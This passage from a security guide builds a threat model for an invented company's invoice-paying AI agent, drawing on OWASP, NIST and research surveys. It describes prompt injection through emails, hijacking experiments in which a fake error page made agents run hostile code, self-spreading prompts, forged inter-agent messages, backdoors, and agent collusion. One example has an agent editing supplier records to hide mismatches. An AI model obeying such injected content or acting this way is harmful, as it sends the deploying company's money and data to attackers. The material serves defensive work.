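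*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) identified 7,973 live servers. It tested 119 that used OAuth and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. A company can't assume that a server is secure just because it uses OAuth. But the tests covered only about 1.5% of the servers found, and the number of flaws doesn't show how serious they were.

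*MCP-38* (2026), a taxonomy of threats to MCP systems, describes how excess authority builds up as developers request permissions for new features but don't remove them after retiring those features. An attacker who manipulates an agent gains the combined powers of all its tools. This could explain why the invoice agent's key still allows refunds, if an earlier version of the system issued them.

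### Permissions for one task

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) breaks least privilege into five levels, which a reviewer can apply to the invoice agent as questions:

- **Tools.** Does the agent have any tool it doesn't need?
- **Calls.** Does the current step need this tool?
- **Arguments.** Are the account and amount the right ones?
- **Data.** Does a lookup return one purchase order or the supplier's whole history?
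- **Delegation.** Does the checking agent receive more authority than its part of the task requires?

Software can set these limits separately for each task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies give employees permissions by role because nobody could reconfigure a person's access for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so a program can work out the permissions when it assigns the work. The paper concludes that the protection should hold as agents become more capable, since no agent can misuse a credential that doesn't exist.

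The argument is sound as long as the program withholds the right credentials. If the program reads a fraudster's email to decide what the task needs, the email may lead it to grant too much access. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* raises this problem for a similar system. The paper also argues that tests should measure wrongly refused requests, delays and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks. If tests measured only blocked attacks, a system that refused every request would get a perfect score.

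### A 300-mailbox account and a ten-minute token

Suppose the invented company has 300 mailboxes, and the invoice agent reads its email through an old service account that can open all of them. The company could replace that account with a token that lets the agent read only the invoice mailbox and expires after ten minutes. The application would request a new token for each invoice, always for the same mailbox, whatever the email contained.

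A thief who stole the service account's key and went unnoticed for 30 days would have 43,200 minutes of access to 300 mailboxes, or almost 13 million mailbox-minutes. A stolen token would give at most ten mailbox-minutes. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of using tokens, because a thief could copy the invoice mailbox, the most useful of the 300 for payment fraud, in a few minutes.

| Attack or error | Service account for 300 mailboxes | Ten-minute token for one mailbox |
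|---|---|---|
| A hostile email tells the agent to search the finance director's mailbox | Succeeds if the agent obeys | Fails |
| A thief finds the credential in a log a week later | Opens all 300 mailboxes | Fails |
| A thief copies the credential while it is valid | Opens all 300 mailboxes | Opens the invoice mailbox for up to ten minutes |
| A hostile email asks for another supplier's invoice from the same mailbox | Succeeds if the agent obeys | Succeeds if the agent obeys |
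| A false invoice contains a fraudster's account number | Succeeds if the agent pays it | Succeeds if the agent pays it |
| The agent misreads €19 as €1,900 | The company overpays | The company overpays |

The application also needs a longer-lasting credential to request each token, and a thief who stole that credential could keep requesting new tokens. The authorisation server should therefore limit this application's tokens to the invoice mailbox. The thief could then read the company's invoices until someone noticed, but not the other 299 mailboxes.

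The token doesn't help in the last three rows because the agent uses only authority it should have. A token limited to a single email would protect other suppliers' invoices, if the mail service offers one. For payments, the company could use something close to Hardy's capability. Ordinary software would read the purchase order and create a token that permits one payment of up to €1,450 to the account on file. A fraudster's email could still persuade the agent to use that token, but the money would go to the real supplier.

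## Checking for threats between agents

A one-payment token limits where the invoice agent can send money, but it still relies on the checking agent's report that the bank details match. A reviewer therefore has to examine what the agents accept from each other as well as what each can do alone.

### What agents trust in each arrangement

| Arrangement | How it works | What the agents trust |
|---|---|---|
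| Orchestrator and workers | One agent divides a task and assigns the parts | Workers trust the orchestrator's instructions, and the orchestrator trusts their reports |
| Peers | Agents of equal rank take turns, debate or vote | Each trusts that the others are honest and reached their views separately |
| Open network | Agents from different organisations find one another and exchange tasks | Each trusts the identity and abilities that a stranger's agent claims |

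In the invoice system, the invoice agent is a small orchestrator and the checking agent is its worker. If suppliers' agents could submit invoices and negotiate payment dates through A2A, the company would also belong to an open network.

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) distinguishes the content that agents produce from the metadata that coordinates their work, such as error messages and progress reports. A company may inspect every invoice for hostile text but not an agent's report that "this file needs a different tool", even though that report can determine which agent acts next.

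A failure in a system with several agents may come from just one of them. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works, suggests removing the connection between the agents and checking how the harm changes. If the harm stays the same, it came from a single agent, as when the invoice agent misreads €19 as €1,900. If it shrinks, the connection was making it worse, and if it disappears, the combination of agents caused it. The test doesn't work for harms such as collusion, which can't exist without a relationship between agents.

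### Forged and altered messages (T12, ASI07)

An attacker who can reach the channel between two agents can forge a message, alter one or resend an old one. OWASP's guide calls this agent communication poisoning (T12), and OWASP's top ten calls the underlying weakness insecure inter-agent communication (ASI07).

Resending is the easiest of these threats to overlook. Suppose the checking agent correctly replies "details match" to a genuine invoice on Monday, and an attacker inside the company's network resends that reply on Tuesday as the answer to a fake invoice. A digital signature wouldn't expose this, because the checking agent did sign the message. The reply should therefore include the invoice number, the account number and an expiry time, and the application should accept it only once.

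*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes an attack called Agent-in-the-Middle, in which the attacker reads and changes messages between agents without compromising any of them. An agent working alone has no such messages to intercept, although an attacker could alter the replies from its tools in much the same way. Encryption and signatures, which companies already use for other software, prevent most of these attacks.

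They don't help when a genuine message is misleading. Yang and colleagues cite research in which reports that were all true led a group of agents to a false conclusion. In a larger version of the invoice system, one agent might report that a bank account is open, another that the holder's name matches the supplier's, and another that the email came from the address on the invoice. All three reports could be true if a fraudster had registered a company under the supplier's name. The agents would still need to compare the account with the supplier's record.

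### Abuse of MCP and A2A (T16)

In OWASP's A2A scenario for T16, a malicious agent manipulates the exchange meant to obtain a user's consent, and the system approves a deletion automatically. In the MCP scenario, an attacker forges a server's response, and an agent trusts it. Sotiropoulos adds an example in which an attacker registers a fake agent with a copy of a genuine agent's description, and other agents send it privileged instructions.

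The MCP attack needs only one agent and one tool server, while the A2A attacks require a second agent. A threat model should list the two separately, partly because the evidence for them differs. Help Net Security reports that a malicious MCP server called postmark-mcp had fifteen harmless versions before its publisher added a line that sent data out. A separate flaw in widely used MCP software, rated 9.6 out of ten for severity, let attackers run code remotely. Both cases concern the connection between an agent and its tools.

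The invented company can skip the A2A half until it lets suppliers' agents connect. It would then need to check that an agent claiming to represent a supplier really does. A clerk could phone the supplier on a known number and confirm the cryptographic key its agent uses. The agent's description of itself isn't enough, since anyone can copy it.

### Escalation through delegation (T14)

Delegation lets an attacker use one agent to exploit another's privileges. In one of OWASP's scenarios for T14, an attacker keeps passing a request between two agents until the system assumes it has already been approved and grants access. Microsoft's entry on inter-agent trust escalation covers a compromised agent that misrepresents its identity or permissions to an orchestrator that doesn't check them. In a single-agent system, the agent can misuse only its own authority.

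#### The hijacking experiments of 2025

Triedman and colleagues tested whether hostile content could take control of a group of honest agents. They gave three open-source frameworks (AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT) ordinary tasks such as opening a web page. The page contained a false error report designed to make the system download and run hostile code. They used up to four models, two wordings of the user's request and three kinds of error message, and ran each combination ten times.

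Averaged across models, the attack succeeded in 45% to 64% of trials in the five arrangements tested. Those averages are approximate, because the simple means of the published per-model rates range from about 49% to 77%. Older prompt injection templates succeeded at most 1% of the time. AutoGen was vulnerable even when its agents took turns in a fixed order, so stopping the orchestrator from choosing the next agent would not have solved the problem.

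A model's refusals gave little protection. GPT-4o never ran this kind of code when a user directly asked it to, but the hostile page succeeded in 58% to 90% of trials with the same model. In one run, the coding agent refused to write harmful code, so the file-reading agent wrote some, with a comment warning against running it, and another agent ran it.

The models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, are now several generations old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The experiment also didn't test a single agent with the same tools. One with a browser and a code tool might have believed the false error report too, so the results don't show how much of the danger came from dividing the work between agents.

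#### Containing a fooled agent

In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) measured separately whether an attack fooled an agent and whether harm followed. Their system had a supervisor, a researcher, a validator and an executor. With authorisation checks in place, one attack fooled the validator every time, but the system carried out no unsafe actions. Adding an observer layer reduced false alarms about hijacked agents from 49% to 7%.

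This is encouraging because the protection held after the model's judgement had failed completely. But authorisation can block only what its rules forbid. The invented company's checking agent has no permission to make payments, so an attacker who fools it can't use it to pay anyone directly. If it wrongly reports "details match", though, the invoice agent could still make a payment it is allowed to make, unless the payment system itself checks the account number.

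Microsoft recommends that every message between agents in high-risk systems carry an identity that the recipient can verify, and that orchestrators never grant extra permissions because an agent claims a certain role. The application should therefore look up the checking agent's permissions and ignore anything that agent claims about them.

### Hostile and infected members (T13)

In one of OWASP's scenarios for T13, a rogue agent splits the approval of a fraudulent transaction among several low-privilege agents so that no manual check occurs. An attacker can also take over an agent that works alone, but that agent has no others to infect.

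Infection works through self-spreading prompts, hostile text that makes an agent repeat it in its own output. The next agent reads that output and does the same. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that the attacker needs no access to the channels between agents, because the infected agent spreads the text through its normal messages.

Triedman and colleagues summarise two early experiments. Lee and Tiwari found in 2024 that self-spreading prompts led groups of agents using GPT-4o to take harmful actions more than 80% of the time. Cohen and colleagues simulated a company in which every email program had an AI assistant. A prompt spread from one assistant to the next and collected confidential data, though its success depended on the model and on how the assistants retrieved older messages.

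The survey also describes a much larger experiment, in which one manipulated image spread to over a million agents. If every infected agent infected one more in each round, a single infection would grow to over a million in 20 rounds (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). In real companies, agents use different models and seldom all communicate with one another, so an infection would probably spread more slowly and might die out.

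Models may also trust other agents more than they trust people. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* cites a study with success rates of 41.2% for direct prompt injection and 82.4% for attacks through another agent. These percentages match 7 and 14 out of 17 models, so they probably count the models that could be attacked successfully, not the attempts that succeeded. If so, the weakness is common among models, but the percentages don't measure how often an attack on any one model works.

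Peer agents can use voting as a defence. A classical result in computer science shows that the honest members of a group can reach agreement if fewer than a third of all members are faulty. A group of seven can therefore tolerate two hostile agents but not three. The result assumes that outsiders can't add members. If an attacker who controlled two of the seven could register two more agents, four of the nine would be hostile. An open network needs rules about who may join before it can rely on votes, yet Yang and colleagues found that 42 of the 44 evaluations they examined kept membership fixed.

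Removing an infected agent doesn't undo what it has done. After taking a compromised checking agent offline, the company would have to recheck every payment that agent had approved and delete any notes the invoice agent had written based on the checking agent's replies. Yang and colleagues found that researchers test this kind of recovery less directly than prevention and containment.

### Cascading failures (T5, ASI08)

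Neither OWASP's example of a cascading failure under T5 nor Sotiropoulos's example for ASI08 needs an attacker. In OWASP's example, one agent mistakes a suspicious transaction for a legitimate one, and other agents then confirm the mistake and act on it. In Sotiropoulos's, a security agent mistakes normal network traffic for an attack, and other agents then shut down healthy systems.

According to SC Media, the symptoms that OWASP associates with ASI08 include rapid spread, spread from one customer's system to another's, and feedback loops that repeat unsafe actions. T5 also applies to single agents because an agent can repeat its own error or save it in memory. But a single agent can't pass the error to other agents that act on it in different ways or appear to confirm it.

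Suppose the checking agent misreads a notice and marks every account at one bank as fraudulent. The invoice agent holds 30 payments and emails 30 suppliers asking for new bank details. When 30 changes arrive within a day, the checking agent treats the rush as further evidence of fraud. The clerk has 30 changes to verify and could easily miss a false one sent by a fraudster.

Ordinary software could interrupt this loop. If the checking agent flagged more than five suppliers in an hour, the application could stop acting on the agent's warnings and alert the clerk. A real wave of fraud would also trigger the rule, so the application should keep holding the payments while it waits for the clerk.

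### When two checks count as one

OWASP recommends having several agents confirm critical decisions. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes.

Suppose the invoice agent and the checking agent each miss 5% of false bank details. If their errors are independent, both agents miss the same false details 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025). If the checking agent just repeats the invoice agent's reading, both miss the same 5%, and the second check adds nothing. Between these extremes, the share that both miss depends on how often the checking agent fails on cases the invoice agent has missed.

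| Checking agent's miss rate on cases the invoice agent missed | Both miss | Missed per 1,000 false invoices |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent errors) | 0.25% | 2.5 |
| 20% | 1% | 10 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 25 |
| 100% (the same errors) | 5% | 50 |

The checking agent's overall miss rate can be 5% in every row, so testing it alone wouldn't reveal the difference. The company has to test the agents together. It could prepare 1,000 invoices with false bank details, collect the 50 or so that the invoice agent misses, and count how many of those the checking agent also misses.

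Yang and colleagues note that agents may agree because they share a model, a prompt, a retrieval system or a poisoned source, even if nobody has made them collude. To make the checks more independent, the company can change several things:

- **Evidence.** The checking agent reads the original invoice and the supplier's record, not the invoice agent's summary.
- **Order.** It reaches its answer before it sees the invoice agent's conclusion.
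- **Method.** It uses a different model or, better, ordinary software makes the comparison.
- **Control.** The two checks use separate credentials and data stores, so an attacker can't corrupt both by changing one.

Even then, 0.25% would be a good estimate only for accidental errors. A fraudster will look for an invoice that fools both agents, and may find one because CAISI found that attacks developed against one model often work on others. Software that compares two account numbers character by character would be a better check here than a second agent, provided that it receives the right numbers, because a persuasive email can't affect the comparison.

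Independent checks also produce more false alarms. If each agent wrongly flags 2% of genuine invoices, independently of the other, and either can hold a payment, together they would delay nearly 4%. With 40 invoices a day, the clerk would have to resolve about 1.6 false alarms instead of 0.8.

### Failures that security lists overlook

Security lists mostly ask what an attacker could do to a group of agents. Two research taxonomies from 2025 start from different questions.

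Hammond and colleagues' *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts failures by the relationship between the agents' goals:

- **Miscoordination.** Agents with the same goal fail to work together. The invoice agent and the checking agent could each assume that the other had verified a new account.
- **Conflict.** Agents with different goals work against each other. A purchasing agent might promise early payment to earn discounts while a cash-management agent delays every payment.
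- **Collusion.** Agents cooperate in a way that harms others. Two suppliers' agents might keep their prices high by copying each other's bids.

All three can happen even when every agent is genuine and every message is authentic. Signatures would prove which agents had colluded on prices, for instance, but wouldn't stop them. The remedies are clear responsibilities, compatible goals and rules about what competing agents may share. Miscoordination is the most urgent for the invoice system because its two agents already share a task.

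Cemri and colleagues' *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* introduced the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), based on records of agents attempting ordinary tasks such as programming. MAST has 14 failure modes in three groups: poor system design, breakdowns between agents, and weak checking of the result. For example, an agent may lose track of the conversation, withhold information that another agent needs, or stop before the task is complete.

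MAST covers whether agents finish their task correctly, so it can miss an attack that leaves the task intact. If the invoice agent paid the right supplier but also emailed that supplier's prices to a competitor, the task would count as a success. But repeating a step five times counts as a failure under MAST, even if the only cost is a few cents. Reviewers should give the taxonomy's full name, because Yang and colleagues also discuss a message-tampering attack called MAST.

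### Incidents, experiments and scenarios

OWASP's categories for threats between agents are based mostly on scenarios and experiments. In its launch post for the top ten, OWASP calls these risks "not theoretical" and says spoofed messages "misdirected entire clusters" of agents, but it doesn't name a case. The guide's scenarios for T5 and T12 to T14 don't name an affected company or product. Microsoft's announcement gives no test result for inter-agent trust escalation.

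Help Net Security's examples from OWASP's 2026 report involve coding agents, software packages and tool servers. None describes a forged message between agents or an infection that spread among them. Similarly, OWASP says the six cases in its April–June 2026 roundup involved AI integrations, coding tools and browser agents.

Such attacks may have happened without appearing in these reports. An investigator could easily record an infection as prompt injection, and a company without logs of its agents' messages might never learn how a false statement spread. Or attackers may not need these methods yet, since sending a hostile email to one agent is simpler.

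The experiments show that attacks between agents can work, but few show that having several agents made the problem worse. Of the 44 evaluations that Yang and colleagues examined, 21 studied failures that a single agent could also suffer, and only six of those included a single agent for comparison. Success rates are also hard to compare because evaluations count different events. A rate of 60% could refer to individual messages in one evaluation and complete runs in another.

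The invented company can make the missing comparison for its own system by running the same test invoices through the invoice agent alone, through both agents, and through the invoice agent with a software check of the account number. If the two agents together let through as many false payments as the invoice agent alone, the company should remove the checking agent, because it adds no protection but does add cost and another message an attacker could forge.

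## Finding gaps with academic taxonomies

So far, the invoice agent's list of threats comes mostly from OWASP, Microsoft and Google. Their lists overlap, so another similar list would probably add little. Academic surveys are more likely to expose a gap because they divide threats in other ways, such as by what an attacker can reach or how long an attack can stay hidden.

### Six surveys and their axes

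Two earlier surveys sort threats by where they arise. *AI Agents Under Threat* (2024) separates threats in the agent's own execution from those in its interactions. *A Survey on Trustworthy LLM Agents* (2025), which OWASP cites, covers six components, some inside the agent and some outside it.

Four surveys from 2026 classify threats along other axes. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues) starts from the attacker's access. An outsider can only change what the agent reads, a user can write to it directly, and an insider can reach its model or memory. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* combines seven layers with the time between planting an attack and the harm it does. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues) labels each threat in four ways. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui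 and colleagues) sorts attacks by mechanism.

| Survey | What divides the threats | Result | Question for a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Agents Under Threat* | Where the threat arises | Two sources, covering four gaps in knowledge | Did the trouble start inside the agent or outside? |
| *A Survey on Trustworthy LLM Agents* | Component | Six components | Which part can fail? |
| Kim and colleagues | The attacker's access | Six routes of attack, leading to seven risks | What can this attacker reach? |
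| *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* | Layer and delay | 28 cells (seven layers × four timescales) | How long could the attack lie unnoticed? |
| Baek and colleagues | Part affected, boundary crossed, property violated, arrangement of agents tested | 32 families of threat | Has anyone tested this threat on a system like ours? |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Causal mechanism | Eight classes | Which step does the attack depend on? |

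Each survey's choice of sources limits the threats it can cover. Kim and colleagues reviewed 128 papers from 2023 to October 2025. Their search terms included the names of OWASP's risks, which favours threats OWASP already lists. The systematic survey reduced 1,634 search results to 116 papers. Baek and colleagues chose 66 studies from 2022 to 2026, leaving out attacks on language models that weren't specific to agents. Truong-Le and colleagues kept 98 of 186 sources, including incident reports and security advisories, but excluded ordinary model errors. A reviewer who relies on their classes could therefore miss the risk that the invoice agent misreads €19 as €1,900.

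Each of the four 2026 surveys has a category with no entry of its own in OWASP's guide or top ten. In the survey by Truong-Le and colleagues, that category is backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger activates. OWASP would file most of these under supply chain compromise (T17), but they need a different kind of test. If the trigger were one supplier's name, the invoice agent could pass every test that didn't mention that supplier.

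*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* adds drift, in which harmful behaviour builds up gradually without anyone planting anything. OWASP's nearest entry is rogue agents (ASI10). Suppose the clerk often approves invoices slightly above the ordered amount, and the agent notes each approval. After a year, the agent might treat a 10% excess as normal, even though every note is true. The company could check for drift by giving the agent the same test invoices every month and comparing its decisions.

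Baek and colleagues include cyber-physical exploitation, such as false sensor readings that lead a robot to move dangerously. The invoice agent controls no machinery, so its reviewer can skip that category. Malicious data injection, the category from Kim and colleagues, is the most useful for the invoice agent.

### False data without an instruction

In malicious data injection, an outsider gives the agent false data but no instruction. Kim and colleagues' examples include a false value for a sensitive financial setting. OWASP's closest entry is memory poisoning (T1), but a reviewer checking for memory poisoning probably won't check the quantities on an invoice.

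Suppose the company orders 100 chairs at €19 each. The supplier delivers 60 but bills for 100. The supplier is genuine, the account number matches the record, and the €1,900 total matches the purchase order and is below the €2,000 limit. An injection detector finds nothing because the invoice contains no hidden text. The agent pays €1,900 for chairs worth €1,140, so the company loses €760 even though the agent followed all its rules.

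In the stricter design, ordinary software pays only against a warehouse delivery record. This would catch the false figure if the software compared quantities and the warehouse staff had counted the chairs. If the staff had instead copied the number from the supplier's delivery note, the false figure would appear in two places and look confirmed.

A more technical version makes false data look as if it came from a trusted source. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes attackers who imitate the markers that separate parts of a prompt. Models interpret these markers loosely, so an inexact imitation can work. For example, a supplier's PDF could include a line that looks like a warehouse database reply and gives the quantity received as 100. The paper demonstrates such attacks on web and coding agents. It classes them as a form of indirect prompt injection,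 whereas Kim and colleagues use that term only for hidden instructions.

The evidence on how easily false data misleads agents is mixed. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) tested six systems that answer questions from databases. The two commercial ones resisted many hijacking attempts but remained vulnerable to misleading evidence. In *ClawSafety* (2026), however, researchers tried 12 successive versions of web pages with false figures, and none misled the agent. A wrong quantity on an otherwise normal invoice may be harder to notice.

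The reviewer can check for this threat by listing every fact that a payment depends on, who supplies it, and who would gain by falsifying it. Here the supplier provides the quantity and gains from exaggerating it. The application should therefore take the quantity directly from the warehouse's count and calculate the payment itself. The company would probably have to build this check, because none of the six open-source agents that Kim and colleagues examined tracked how untrusted data influences tool calls.

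### Categories that overlap

A good taxonomy has categories that don't overlap, covers the known cases, and leads different readers to put the same case in the same category.

Overlap matters most when people count incidents or divide up work. *MCP-38* gives the example of a tool that changes its behaviour after a company has approved it. This threat fits several entries in OWASP's agentic top ten but none precisely.

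Truong-Le and colleagues avoid this by giving each attack one class and providing rules for doubtful cases. An attack is prompt injection if a hostile email makes the invoice agent pay immediately, and memory poisoning if the email makes the agent save a false note that the theft depends on. They record the point of entry, the trigger and the harm separately, so a reviewer can still see that the memory poisoning attack began with an email.

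Baek and colleagues allow an attack to have several labels in each of their four dimensions. This works well for a threat model, where an extra label does little harm and may remind someone of another control, but less well for statistics, because one attack can count toward several totals.

Categories can also be too broad to guide the choice of defence. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* tests whether attacks with the same label need the same defence. It gives two cases that would fall under insecure plugins in OWASP's older list for language models. One is postmark-mcp, the malicious tool server, and the other is a flaw in the coding assistant GitHub Copilot that let a project file run code. The survey's defence against the first is to verify where components come from, and its defence against the second is to isolate what tools return.

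The survey also offers a theorem to support its layers. If a control reads only one layer's data, and an attack changes only another layer's data, then:

Pr(alarm with the attack) = Pr(alarm without the attack)

The proof is short, because the control receives the same input with or without the attack. For instance, a filter on incoming email can't detect that someone has edited the agent's notes directly in the database. But the result follows almost immediately from the survey's definition of layers as sharing no data. The survey itself notes that dangerous attacks often cross several layers, which gives the controls on each layer a chance to detect something.

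### Whether readers agree

Truong-Le and colleagues had two coders read the sources independently and record the attacks they found. One recorded 280 and the other 251. Together they found 367 different attacks, 164 of which both had recorded. Both coders assigned a class to 159 of those 164, and they chose the same class for 125 of the 159 (78.6%).

Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 1 meaning complete agreement and 0 meaning no more than chance. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) gives the formula, in which pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance:

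κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Truong-Le and colleagues report a kappa of 0.75, which implies about 15% agreement expected by chance, since (0.786 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.15) ≈ 0.75. Kappa can be misleading when nearly all cases have the same answer. On another question, these coders agreed 99% of the time, yet kappa was close to zero because the answer hardly varied between sources.

The result of 0.75 is good, but it covers only attacks that both coders found. The coders both found, and classified the same way, 125 of the 367 attacks, or 34%. Much of the difficulty therefore came before classification, in noticing an attack and deciding whether two descriptions referred to one attack or two. Reviewers of the invoice system would have the same problem. One reviewer might record the flood of junk invoices and the missing reply from the checking agent as one threat, and another as two.

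Coders have agreed more closely on other taxonomies. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Cemri and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.88 with human coders for MAST's 14 failure modes. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), two researchers examined 303 paid tasks on a marketplace where agents hire people, and reached a kappa of 0.81 when sorting the suspicious ones into six kinds of abuse. The two researchers started from the same fixed set of tasks, so they had less to disagree about than coders searching for attacks in long papers.

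These figures don't apply to OWASP's lists, but the company can run a small test of its own. Two reviewers separately assign one ASI code to each of 20 short threat descriptions, then discuss every mismatch. If they keep disagreeing over goal hijacking (ASI01) and tool misuse (ASI02), they need a written rule for choosing between them.

### Whether the lists cover the threats

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* scored 16 frameworks against 193 threats. OWASP's work on agents had the highest coverage, at 65.3%. The ATFAA model from *Securing Agentic AI* (2025), which has nine threats in five domains, was the most specific about system architecture among the non-OWASP frameworks.

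The scoring scale may explain why OWASP got 65.3% even though the paper found that no framework covered a majority of any category. The paper used a three-point scale, apparently from 1 for no coverage to 3 for full coverage, so a framework that covered nothing would still get 33%. If so, OWASP's average was 1.96, slightly less than halfway between no coverage and full coverage.

The 193 threats are also a doubtful basis for scoring frameworks. The researchers used generative AI to produce about 1,700 candidates, had a specialist review them, and organised the results into the final list. A framework could therefore lose points for omitting a threat that has never occurred. Still, coverage was weakest for data leakage and the unpredictability of agents' behaviour. Data leakage was also missing from the invoice agent's list until the reviewer applied Google's two headings.

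Real incidents make a better test. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) examines skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. It fits seven documented incidents into a taxonomy of seven categories and 19 scenarios. This is encouraging, but the taxonomy was itself built from real-world evidence, so later incidents would be a harder test. Seven incidents is also a small sample. Even if they had been chosen at random, as many as 35% of all incidents could fall outside the taxonomy, at the 95% confidence level.

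Research on software supply chains offers a more thorough method. *Closing the Chain* (2025) used published reports to break three major cases, SolarWinds, Log4j and XZ Utils, into attack techniques. It then matched the techniques to protective tasks and looked for tasks missing from ten security frameworks. The invented company could break down EchoLeak, the GitHub exploit and the Replit deletion in the same way, then check whether its threat model has a control for each step.

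Controls also have gaps. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 pairings of an attack with a safeguard proposed for it. Researchers had tested 278 of them, and only 32 showed strong protection. Of the 452 safeguards in the survey, 388 are meant to prevent or detect attacks, and just 16 to repair damage or help with recovery. A company that takes all its controls from this literature will therefore have little guidance on what to do after a false payment.

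### Weaknesses in the surveys' evidence

Much of the evidence comes from old models. Baek and colleagues looked closely at 22 experimental studies that had released code, data or other materials. Eight of the studies appeared in 2023 or 2024, so they can't have tested current models. The most detailed case study by Kim and colleagues concerns flaws in AutoGPT from the same two years. The success rates are out of date, but the categories may still be useful because agents still read outsiders' text and use tools.

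Laboratory conditions also differ from real use. According to *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), attackers in early experiments had full access to the inner workings of a model that wasn't part of an agent. In later experiments, they attacked agents from the outside, which is closer to what a fraudster can do. Of the 22 studies Baek and colleagues examined, 16 tested single agents and only seven tested a defence.

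Baek and colleagues recommend distinguishing between a changed response, a redirected agent and verified harm to a system, so that success rates are easier to compare. If a hostile email makes the invoice agent order a payment of €5,000 and the payment system holds it for the clerk, the attacker has redirected the agent but taken no money. An experiment that ended when the agent ordered the payment would count the attack as a success.

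The surveys also rely on many of the same papers. Those by Kim, Baek, Truong-Le and their respective colleagues all cite *BadAgent*, a 2024 paper on backdoors. Truong-Le and colleagues also cite at least eight of Baek and colleagues' 22 studies. Selection rules can add to this overlap. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* required at least 20 citations for papers up to 2024 from outside the leading venues, which favours work that other researchers already cite. When several surveys include the same category, they may therefore all be relying on one experiment.

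Counting papers is a poor way to rank threats. The systematic survey reports that slow or dormant attacks on its top three layers (groups of agents, outside components and governance) account for 9 of its 144 classifications, or 6.3%, although they occupy six of the 28 cells in its taxonomy. It concludes that researchers have neglected serious threats, which may be true, but such attacks could also be rare or hard to reproduce. One person assigned all the classifications, and the survey did not test whether a second person would agree with them.

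Truong-Le and colleagues warn that their counts don't measure how common or severe attacks are. Their largest class, attacks on tools and MCP, has 70 attacks from 21 papers, while prompt injection has 57 from 38. A few papers that describe many variants can make a class look large. The invented company should rank the false delivery quantity by how often suppliers deliver too little and how much the company could lose each time, such as the €760 for the chairs.

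## Comparing the result with government guidance

The invoice agent's threat list now combines entries from OWASP, Microsoft, Google and academic surveys. Governments have also published their own accounts of what can go wrong with agents, most of them since January 2026. None of the US or joint documents discussed here legally binds the invented company, but they may reveal gaps in the list, and a customer or insurer may ask whether the company has followed them.

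### The US request for information

On 8 January 2026, CAISI, the part of NIST that ran the 2025 hijacking tests, asked the public how to secure AI agents. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) covers agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves. That includes the invoice agent, because it makes payments, but not a chatbot that only answers questions from company documents.

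CAISI set aside dangers that agents share with other software, such as faulty login checks, and divided the rest into three classes:

- **Adversarial attacks.** Someone manipulates the model through its training data or through what it reads while working, as with hidden text in an invoice.
- **Backdoors.** Someone deliberately gives the model a hidden behaviour.
- **Harm from uncompromised models.** The model damages security without any attacker, as when the invoice agent edits supplier records to reduce mismatches.

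NIST's request gives failures without an attacker one of only three classes, whereas OWASP covers them mainly in two entries (T7 and ASI10). The boundaries between NIST's classes are loose. The full request puts poisoned training data in the first class, but a shorter NIST summary puts it with insecure models. The three classes are also not a complete threat model, because they leave out the theft of a payment key or a clerk's password.

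Respondents could comment on threats, protective practices, ways to assess an agent, limits on its environment, and priorities for research and government. A reviewer could use two of the detailed questions unchanged. The first is how far people can undo an agent's unwanted actions. The invented company could restore an edited supplier record from an earlier copy, but it can't recall an email, and it may recover a payment only if it acts within hours. Adding "can we undo this?" to each entry in the threat model would show which actions need a check beforehand.

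The other question concerns people who deal with an agent without using it, such as the suppliers in the invoice agent example. If a false alarm leads the agent to email 30 suppliers for new bank details, it does the company little harm, but the suppliers learn to answer the kind of message a fraudster would send.

### What the respondents said

NIST received more than 80 substantive comments. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a digest for the Technology Policy Institute, reports that respondents broadly agreed that indirect prompt injection is the main threat. Several argued that at least one fixed rule outside the model must limit what an agent does. Some of them, such as CrowdStrike and Elastic, sell security products, but the Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading AI developers, took the same position. Its members have little to gain from admitting that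 their models aren't secure on their own.

Two think tanks cited attacks that got past defences more than 90% of the time. Those attackers adapted to the defence they faced, so the figure doesn't measure the chance that any one hostile email succeeds. It still supports the respondents' conclusion that a model's refusal should not count as a control.

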